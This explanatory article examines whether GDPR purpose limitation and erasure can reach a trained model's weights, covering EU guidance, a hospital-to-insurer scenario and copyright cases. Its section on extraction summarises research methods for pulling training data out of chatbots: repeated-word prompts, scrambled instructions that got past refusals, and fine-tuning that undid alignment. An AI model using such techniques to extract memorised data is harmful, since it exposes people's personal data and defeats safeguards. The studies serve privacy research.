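# Can purpose limitation be enforced on what a trained model has learned?

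## What do purpose limitation and the right to erasure require, and what does training do to data?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that requires an organisation to decide why it is collecting information about people before it does so, and not to use the information later in ways incompatible with that purpose. The right to erasure entitles a person, on certain grounds, to have an organisation delete the information it holds about them. Both rules are easiest to apply to records, such as a customer file or a hospital chart. Training a machine-learning model complicates them because it turns many records into a set of numbers, the model's weights. Whoever holds the weights can copy them, sell them and put them to new uses long after the records have been deleted. Whether the two rules apply to the weights depends partly on legal wording and partly on what training does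 to data.

### The rules in the GDPR

The central legal text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to organisations established in the Union, and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Processing" means almost anything an organisation can do with such data, including storing or destroying it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller. Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission, to enforce the regulation. The regulation does not cover anonymous information, from which nobody could identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

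Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b), a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with them. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), which approaches the rule from both law and computer science, splits it into purpose specification and compatible use. Purpose specification requires the controller to define what the data is for before collecting it, and compatible use governs everything the controller does with the data afterwards. According to the paper, the rule aims to manage risk, because the fewer lawful uses a body of data has, the fewer ways it can harm the people it describes.

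Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR forbids incompatible uses of personal data, but not all new uses. Article 6(4) lists factors for controllers to consider when judging compatibility, including the link between the old purpose and the new. Scientific research, if subject to safeguards, is not considered incompatible with the original purpose, whatever that was.

A controller needs a legal basis as well as a purpose. Article 6(1) lists six legal bases, including consent and "legitimate interests". The latter allows processing that is necessary for a lawful interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it. Article 9 also prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent.

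Under Article 17 a person can demand erasure on any of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had;
- the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains;
- the person objects and the objection prevails;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- some other law requires deletion;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

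The right to erasure does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. Nor does it apply where the data is needed for research that erasure would probably make impossible or seriously impair. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of what the controller did before the withdrawal. Article 19 requires a controller that erases data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

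Article 21 also gives people the right to object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. If someone objects, the controller must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. This right matters most to people whose data a developer took from the web, because they seldom gave consent that they could withdraw.

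Article 58(2) gives supervisory authorities their corrective powers. They can warn or reprimand a controller, order it to honour a person's request, tell it how and by when to bring its processing into compliance, limit or ban the processing, order erasure, and impose fines. The list does not mention trained models, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, reads the powers broadly. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an authority that finds unlawful training may order the controller to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate.

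Some of this wording may change. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR but is not yet law. According to KIberblick's German explainer *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state explicitly that legitimate interest can support processing personal data to develop and operate AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that people would keep a right to object, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would leave the definition of personal data unchanged.

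### From examples to weights

A model might be trained to estimate from a recording of someone speaking whether the speaker has depression. Its developers might start with randomly set weights and two thousand recordings, each labeled 1 if clinicians diagnosed the speaker with depression and 0 if they did not. The training program feeds in a recording, and the model turns it into a number between 0 and 1 through a long series of arithmetic steps that use the weights as multipliers.

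Suppose the number is 0.3 and the label is 1. The program measures how wrong the prediction was with a formula known as the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which here comes to about 1.2; a prediction of 0.9 would have scored about 0.1. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next recording, or more often the next small batch, and goes through the whole collection many times until the errors stop shrinking. In symbols, each step is

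w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), x(t))

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, x(t) for the batch in use, η for a small step size, and g for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight.

When training ends, the developers have a file of numbers. They need only that file and the code that does the arithmetic to run the model on a new voice. If they deleted all two thousand recordings, the model would still give the same answers.

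Developers of large models usually train in two stages. They first pretrain a model from scratch on a vast, general collection of data, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it by continuing the same procedure from the resulting weights on a smaller collection chosen for a particular job. For example, a hospital with two thousand recordings might fine-tune a speech model that a company had pretrained on many thousands of hours of other people's voices. The final weights would reflect both collections.

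A controller's duty to inform the people in the data tends to differ between the two stages. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a version for public consultation, give an example of each. In the first, a developer gathers twenty years of forum and social media pages without direct identifiers. It has no practical way to contact the people concerned, so it may publish a general notice instead. In the second, a provider fine-tunes a language model on the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their names and email addresses, so it must inform each of them.

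A model is also only one part of the system a user interacts with. The system may include a filter that blocks certain outputs, access controls that limit who can send queries, and retrieval, in which software looks up documents in a database and adds them to the model's input. The operator can delete data from the retrieval database like any other record. A filter can keep a name out of the output without changing the weights. A company that obtains only the weight file gets none of these other parts, or any protection they provided.

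### Deleting a row and deleting an influence

Software can find a patient's entry in a database by name or number and delete it without changing the others. Apart from backups and copies, the data is then gone. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, trained models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships in the training data. A large language model has billions of these parameters. Each batch of training examples slightly changes a great many of them, so each parameter's final value reflects a very large number of small changes. How far these values still count as personal data is disputed.

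An average shows the difficulty on a small scale. A clinic computes the mean pitch of a hundred patients' voices and then deletes one patient's recording. The mean still includes that patient. In this case the repair is easy: multiply the mean by 100, subtract the patient's value, divide by 99. (The clinic does need the value it has just deleted.)

Such a simple subtraction doesn't give the right result for a neural network. The gradient g in the formula depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. If one recording had been left out, every later step would have started from slightly different weights. The straightforward way to find the weights that training would have produced without the recording is to retrain without it, which is feasible for a small speech model but takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. Researchers have developed methods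 that need less computation, known as machine unlearning. *Position* (2025) advocates using them for regulatory compliance, but cites several works that raise doubts about whether they achieve their goals. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines state that once training is over, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model".

### The hospital, the patients and the insurer

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a scenario in which a research group at a public university hospital wants to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings for that purpose. The group successfully trains a model to predict conditions such as depression or anxiety from speech. An insurance company then acquires the model and runs it on hotline callers to help assess the risk each applicant presents.

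The story is invented, but detecting psychiatric disorders from speech is an active field with commercial products. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that both the recordings and the model's weights are anonymous. Under those assumptions, the GDPR does not prevent the sale. It applies again only when the insurer calculates a diagnosis for a particular applicant. The insurer can then ask for consent, which applicants can hardly refuse if refusing means their application fails. The insurer might also build the model into a larger scoring routine, so that the suspected illness affects the result without appearing as an output.

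The recordings are probably harder to anonymise than we assumed. *Privacy rethink needed for AI using speech in healthcare* (2026), a news report on recent research, explains that the vocal features that reveal disease also identify the speaker, and that current anonymisation techniques do not solve this problem. So suppose instead that the hospital can still link each recording to a patient, and that one patient hears about the insurer and writes to complain. She could be asking for any of three things: that the hospital delete her recordings, that it remove their influence from the model, or that someone stop the insurer from using the model on applicants.

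A request for deletion fits Article 17 best. Once she withdraws her consent, the hospital must erase the files unless it has another legal ground for processing them or can show that erasure would seriously impair the research. Erasing the files does not change the weights in the hospital's copy of the model or the insurer's, and the insurer continues to score callers. Her withdrawal also does not make the training unlawful if it was lawful when it took place.

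If she asks the hospital to remove her influence from the model, it can retrain on the other patients' recordings. The insurer's copy would also need to be replaced. Even if the insurer accepts the replacement, a model trained on 1,999 patients will detect depression about as well as one trained on 2,000, so the applicants are no better off. Retraining also doesn't delete her recordings from the hospital's archive, if they are still there. Deleting recordings can even make it harder to remove her influence, because a hospital that erased all of them after training, as a careful one might, has nothing left to retrain on.

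A contract or a supervisory authority can bar the insurer's use. Under Article 58(2), the authority can ban the processing of applicants' personal data. A ban protects the callers as soon as the insurer obeys it, but it does not remove the patient's recordings or her influence on the weights. A ban addressed to the insurer also would not cover an employer who received a copy of the model to screen job candidates.

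Erasure and limits on use also benefit different people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier stress that reusing a model threatens anyone its new owner runs it on, whether or not their data went into it. An applicant who was never a patient has no recording for the hospital to erase and no influence on the weights to remove, so only a limit on the model's use helps that applicant.

Destroying every copy of the model would remove the patients' influence and end the insurer's use of it, but would also destroy the diagnostic tool the patients volunteered for. Even then, the hospital could share the dataset and the insurer could train its own model, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe as a second case. They point to UK Biobank, a health research database that shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers.

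## Do a model's weights contain personal data?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assumed that the weights in the hospital scenario were anonymous, so the GDPR did not prevent the sale of the model. If the weights contained personal data, the hospital would be processing patients' data whenever it stored or copied the model file, and so would the insurer after buying it. Both would need a legal basis and a compatible purpose, and a patient could ask either to erase her data from the weights. If the file contains no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training and any personal data that people later put into the model or get out of it, but it does not restrict copying or selling the file.

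### What researchers have extracted

Nobody can find a person's address by reading billions of weights, so researchers use extraction, which means prompting the model and checking whether its output matches the training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated 600,000 passages, picked out 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised, and confirmed that 604 of these contained text from the training data. Some included individuals' names, phone numbers and addresses, and in a few cases these details appeared in only one training document.

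In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to output other text instead, some of it from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries.

Later studies measure how often extraction succeeds. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public. They estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses. They checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by hand, and gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text that came before each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights,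 reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers.

An attacker doesn't always need the original text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested this by sending 5,000 blank email headers to GPT-J-6B, another open model. On average, its replies contained 374 distinct addresses that appear in its training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. A few may have been lucky guesses, since many Enron addresses follow the same pattern.

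A model can also reveal personal data when the prompt is a translation of the original text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, translated 4,695 English passages that lead up to an email address into four other languages. Llama 3.2 3B, a small multilingual model from Meta, completed 329 addresses from the English passages and 195 from the French ones. The researchers searched the web for a sample of their translations and found no matches, so the models had probably never seen them. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss many leaks.

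Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they refuse some requests and filter some outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four of them the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers sent many scrambled versions of the instruction. These figures are from the best runs, with different settings for each model, and most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and failed to extract it. The companies have since released newer models.

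Refusals and filters can hide what the weights still hold. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text had far less effect. The models had probably memorised the books in pretraining.

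### Memorised or guessed

A model can also output a sentence from its training data simply because the sentence is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested for this by comparing Wikipedia passages that a model had seen with similar ones published after its training cutoff. The model, OLMo 2 32B, is open. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions are not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing explains few of the matches at that length. Email addresses and phone numbers are usually only a few tokens long, so they fall in the range where false alarms are most common.

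Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that guessing explains most reported leaks of personal data. Anyone who knows a person's name and her employer's web address can make a decent guess at her email address. The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, and in most of these cases the prompt already contained nearly all the answer. Some prompts, for example, included a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When the researchers left out prompts with this much overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero.

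This is good reason to treat the raw rates for email addresses as upper limits, but guessing probably doesn't account for every address recovered. Nazare and colleagues also reworded their English passages while keeping the same people and topics, and the number of email addresses recovered fell to between a quarter and a third of the original number. A model that only guessed from names should have done about as well as before, so the exact wording of the training text mattered. The long passages from books are even harder to explain as guesses.

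Text can also be memorised and still be practically impossible to extract. If a model outputs a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10^−21 probability of producing a passage on each attempt, a 95% chance of extracting it takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, Cooper and colleagues calculate, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The passage can still count as memorised, because the model is even less likely to produce comparable text that it wasn't trained on. By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries. The GDPR counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, so the smaller figure is probably closer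 to what matters legally. That figure depends on the extraction method, though, and the same researchers mention a search technique that extracts some low-probability text with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

### Whose data a model memorises

Models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that the extractable share of training text grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size and of the number of copies in the training data. Subramani and colleagues recovered 2.3% of email addresses from the smallest Pythia model they tested and 19.6% from the largest. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models for facts about 200 people and found that memorisation increased with model size and with a person's presence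 on the web. A politician's birthday is therefore much more likely to be in the weights than a private person's.

Rarity can also increase memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) showed mathematically that when a dataset contains many unusual examples, a model may have to memorise them to reach the best possible accuracy. A model can learn to handle a typical example from the many others like it, but it can learn about an unusual one only from that example. In the hospital's dataset, a patient with a rare speech disorder would probably leave a more distinctive trace in the weights than one who sounds like many others.

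### Three legal positions

*Algorithms that Remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) raised the legal question before large language models were common. It discusses membership inference, which can show whether someone was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs features of that data from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker who knows a person's name might recover a recognisable image of their face from a facial recognition model. The paper compares models vulnerable to these attacks to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone with the right additional information can still identify people. It concludes that the law may treat some models as personal data, which would extend rights such as access and erasure to the model itself.

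Hamburg's data protection authority concluded the opposite about language models in *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), where it argued that storing one is not in itself processing personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and stores only mathematical relationships between them, and that no token or relationship identifies anyone. It accepted that extraction attacks exist but doubted that they were practical enough to change this conclusion. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but they have no right to erasure from the weights.

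The point about tokens is the weaker part of the Hamburg argument. A compressed patient list contains no readable names either, yet nobody doubts that it is personal data. The point about effort is stronger, because for most private individuals in a huge training set, no one has shown that their data can be extracted with reasonable effort.

The EDPB said in its 2024 opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so authorities must decide case by case. It ruled out anonymity from the start only for models that are meant to give out personal data from their training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. In other models, it said, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and the encoding makes no difference if someone can extract the information.

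### The two-part test

Under paragraph 43 of the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in its training set is insignificant. This applies to data extracted directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface, and to data that users obtain through queries, intentionally or not. Both likelihoods must take into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

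This likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so the test is hard to pass. Even the smallest Pythia model in the Subramani study completed 2.3% of the email addresses. If just one of those was a real person's address that the model had memorised and an outsider could plausibly extract, the model would fail the test.

Authorities should consider how distinctive the training data is, who has access to the model, what other information those people could obtain, how much time and money that would take, and how technology is developing. They should also consider people who were not meant to have the model. An output filter may help meet the second condition but not the first.

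Paragraph 46 distinguishes publicly available models from internal ones that only employees can use. An unknown number of people could attack a public model, using unknown methods, so an authority may expect it to withstand more attacks. The hospital's model might therefore count as anonymous on a secure server but not once someone posts the file online, even though its weights are the same.

A controller that claims a model is anonymous must prove it. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. According to the EDPB, a supervisory authority that is not convinced by the documentation could find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

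### Personal data for whom?

The opinion does not settle whether the same weights can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar question about ordinary records in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that they had not been told Deloitte would receive the comments.

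The court held that coded data can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were.

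The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, turn this relative concept into a procedure. An organisation first works out for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous, and then applies three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that belongs to a single individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data with information about the same individual from elsewhere.
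- No Inference: nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful.

An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data in question rather than on general knowledge. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to examine whether the failure would really allow someone to identify a person.

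The third criterion is the most important for models, which rarely contain separate records. One way to check it is to produce the data with and without a person's record. If a conclusion about her follows only from the version with her record, it depends on that record. For a model, this means training it again without her record. Differential privacy is a training technique meant to keep the difference between the two models small by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result.

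In the hospital scenario, the third criterion leaves out the people Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier were most worried about. If the insurer's model infers that a caller has depression, and she was never a patient, the inference does not depend on any record of hers. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a bank uses data on past loans to assess a new applicant. The loan data can still be anonymous despite that inference. The result may be different for a patient, because anyone who could tell that her voice was in the training set would learn that she had been a psychiatric patient.

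### One file, two holders

Suppose a software company replaces every name in its customers' emails with a code, then fine-tunes a language model on the coded emails. It keeps the original emails and the list of codes, and sells a copy of the weights to a retailer. The model has memorised part of an email in which customer 4471 explains that she missed a payment because of chemotherapy.

The software company can prompt the model with the beginning of the email, get the rest, and look up the code. The recovered passage works like a record, even though the weights contain no rows to isolate, and the company's list links it to a name. The inference about her health is specific and meaningful. The weights are therefore personal data for the software company.

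The retailer has neither the emails nor the list. The model might still output the passage for the retailer, just as GPT-J-6B produced addresses when given only blank headers, but the retailer would not know who customer 4471 is. If nothing else in the passage identifies her, the same weights could be anonymous for the retailer. She could then ask the software company to erase her data from its copy, but the GDPR would give her no such right against the retailer.

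That result would change if the software company had missed a single email signature with a full name and phone number, and the model had memorised it. The weights would then be personal data for the retailer too, even if it lacked the skills to extract the signature, as long as it could easily hire someone who had them. Under the draft guidelines, a contract that forbids extraction does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection. If the retailer is likely to pass the weights on to someone who may be able to identify the customer, the weights also count as personal data for that transfer.

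If the retailer runs the model only on the software company's behalf, whether the weights contain personal data is judged from the software company's perspective for both of them. A retailer that sends queries to the software company's servers never holds the weights, so it only has to consider whether the outputs contain personal data. Most large language models learn from web pages that contain real names. When a developer publishes the weights of such a model, a customer can often extract the same personal data as the developer, so the relative concept will rarely help either of them.

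### California and the copyright courts

California's legislature settled part of the question by definition. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The test is what a system can output, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether tokens or weights are data about a person. But the law's definition of personal information excludes much publicly available information, so the law may not cover much of what developers collect from the web.

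In November 2025 two courts considered under copyright law whether a model contains a copy of its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the presence of the lyrics in the weights was itself a reproduction, even in the form of probability values. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

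A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image-generating model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case concerned song lyrics that anyone could get out of ChatGPT with a simple request. In London, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its pictures.

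Neither ruling decides whether weights are personal data, because copyright protects a particular expression, while data protection law protects information about people. A model that states a patient's diagnosis in new words copies nobody's text but may still disclose her personal data. A model can also memorise a whole song without containing any information about an identifiable person.

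## Does the purpose for which data was collected limit what a model may be used for?

Purpose limitation governs training on personal data and the use of a model on a particular person. Between those two stages, when someone stores, copies or sells the model's weights, it applies only if the weights contain personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) divide a model's life into the same three stages in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*. They consider the middle stage decisive because a model can then move from the setting it was built for into another.

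### The compatibility test

The patients in the hospital scenario volunteered their recordings to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Training a diagnostic model serves exactly that purpose, so the hospital doesn't have to ask whether the training is compatible with it. Many other organisations do have to ask. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty-programme data to train models, but often want to reuse existing data for that.

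Suppose that the hospital had recorded consultations for the patients' own treatment and only later thought of training a model. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for the hospital to weigh, and it may consider others. The table applies the five factors first to training the model and then to selling it to the insurer, assuming that the weights still contain personal data about patients.

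| Factor | Training a diagnostic model | Selling the model to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Close: both concern the diagnosis and treatment of the same illnesses | Weak: the insurer wants to price risks or turn applicants down |
| Context of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller | Patients may expect a clinic to learn from its cases, though perhaps not by training software | Patients confide in a clinic and do not expect it to supply an insurer |
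| Nature of the data | Health data, which calls for a stricter assessment | The same |
| Possible consequences for the people in the data | Slight, as long as the hospital keeps the model secure | The insurer could extract details about patients, or learn that someone was one |
| Safeguards | Codes instead of names, restricted access, training methods that limit memorisation | The hospital loses control of the file and has to rely mostly on a contract |

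The training is probably compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but the sale almost certainly isn't. The GDPR's presumption in favour of scientific research strengthens the case for the training, although the hospital would still need an exception to the ban on processing health data.

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, made a similar distinction in an annex on big data to its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). Under the opinion, organisations that look for trends and correlations should keep that analysis separate from any decisions about the people in the data. Those that want to analyse or predict the behaviour of individuals and act on the results almost always need those individuals' consent.

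The fourth factor leaves out some of the people a model can harm. It concerns consequences for the "data subjects", who in the hospital's case are the patients in its recordings. Someone who was never a patient but is refused insurance because of the model is not among them. Read literally, the factor allows the hospital to rate the consequences as modest even if thousands of strangers will lose their insurance because of the model.

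A separate compatibility test applies to those strangers' recordings, because the insurer collected them to handle calls. Checking them for signs of depression would fail this test too, because it is a new purpose with a weak link to the old one and serious consequences for the caller. The insurer would then need consent, the usual alternative. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, part of a set of guidelines for researchers, includes a checklist under which controllers should check that a new purpose is compatible or get specific consent for it. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, so an applicant who had no real choice could challenge it, though few people who have just applied for insurance are likely to do so.

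The test has other weaknesses. Controllers apply it to themselves, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find its criteria so vague that they permit a great deal. They also read the test as binding mainly the original controller. A company that buys a dataset needs a legal basis for its own processing, but the seller's purpose no longer restricts it. If they are right, the test can stop the transfer only when the hospital decides whether to sell.

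It is also unclear what a controller gains by passing the compatibility test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that Article 6(4) only explains what "compatible" means, so the controller still needs one of the six legal bases for the new use. But according to recital 50, in the GDPR's preamble, compatible processing needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. The answer determines whether the hospital's legal basis for treating patients also covers training on their consultations.

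In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB left the question of whether purposes are compatible to the national authorities. It listed the subject in paragraph 17 among those it would not analyse, though it noted that Article 6(4) may be relevant to developing and deploying models.

### How specific a purpose must be

A compatibility test compares a new purpose with the original one, so a controller that describes the original purpose broadly enough can make almost any new purpose compatible with it. The GDPR's requirement that purposes be "specified" is meant to prevent this. In its 2013 opinion, the Working Party gave "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. How much detail is required depends on the context and the data.

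By that standard, "developing a general-purpose AI model" looks closer to "future research" than to "predicting depression from speech". The regulators have not rejected it outright as a stated purpose, but they want more than that phrase alone.

In paragraph 64 of the opinion, the EDPB accepted that a developer may not know early on how its model will be deployed. But the EDPB said some of the context should already be clear, and authorities should expect the developer to describe it. Its examples are the type of model, the model's expected functions, whether the developer will keep it in-house or distribute it, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce.

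The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on web scraping add little. Paragraph 23 restates the rule and refers readers to the opinion. Paragraph 50 discusses general-purpose models whose precise use is still undecided, and recommends stating whether the objective of the development is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. But that paragraph is about legitimate interests, and the guidelines distinguish an interest, the broader benefit a company hopes for, from the purpose of the processing. A developer therefore can't safely conclude from paragraph 50 that "a commercial model for outside customers" is a specific enough purpose.

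The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a stricter position in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It treated developing a model and developing an application based on that model as different purposes. It also warned that a developer whose stated purpose is only to develop a generative AI model will have trouble explaining which processing that purpose covers and why it needs particular kinds of personal data.

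France's authority, the CNIL, offers developers a clearer way to comply. In its how-to sheets on AI (2024), it says the developer of a general-purpose system should state the type of system and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. "Developing a generative AI" would not be enough, but the developer could state that it is developing a large language model that can answer questions, write emails and reports, translate, summarise and classify text. The CNIL also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions that the design excludes.

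All these authorities would probably reject the bare label, and at least the CNIL would accept a list of capabilities. Such a list describes what a model can do but hardly limits what anyone does with it. For example, the description "classifies text" covers both sorting discharge letters and ranking job applicants. The hospital's stated purpose could have the same problem. The insurer's use is plainly outside the purpose "to help doctors diagnose depression in psychiatric patients", but it fits the purpose "to develop a model that detects depression from speech".

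### When the training itself was unlawful

The Irish authority had also asked the EDPB what happens to a model whose developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. The EDPB answered with three scenarios, all involving training without a valid legal basis. It did not analyze other breaches, such as failing to inform people.

A company might train a speech model on recordings it had no right to use, then deploy the model itself while the weights still retain personal data. If an authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, it can't go on using that data in deployment. Without such an order, the authority has to decide case by case whether development and deployment had separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for development affects deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interests for deployment, it must weigh the unlawful training when balancing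 its interests against those of the people recorded, who may not, for example, expect any further use of their data.

In the second scenario, the weights retain personal data, but another company acquires the model and deploys it. Each company is responsible for its own processing. The authority should check whether the buyer made an appropriate assessment before using the model, covering where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. If that decision was published, the buyer would struggle to claim it was unaware of it. The assessment should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater.

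The EU's *AI Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take the seller's declaration into account when they assess the buyer, but need not accept it as proof. Technical protection, such as a filter that prevents access to the personal data, can also count in the buyer's favour if it is built in so that the buyer can't get around it.

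In the third scenario, the company anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. If running the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect that. Once customers enter personal data, the GDPR covers that data, but the unlawful training should not affect whether the new processing is lawful.

The company still has to prove that its model is anonymous, and an authority can still act against the original training. But if no authority acts, a company that trained a model unlawfully and then anonymised it well may keep using it. Some national laws may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules, though it is unclear whether this would cover an anonymous model.

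The hospital's case does not fit any of the three scenarios, because the model was trained lawfully. If the model's weights are also anonymous, an authority has no earlier infringement to correct, and the weights contain no personal data to which the original purpose could apply. The insurer is then in a stronger position than the buyer in the second scenario, even though the patients object just as much to its use of the model.

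### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model, whether or not its weights are personal data. They propose two rules:

- **Purpose limitation for models:** anyone may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected.
- **Purpose limitation for training datasets:** anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and must train and use the model in line with those purposes.

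The first rule would prevent the insurer from using the hospital's model, either directly or as part of a larger scoring system. The second would prevent it from obtaining the anonymised recordings and training its own model on them.

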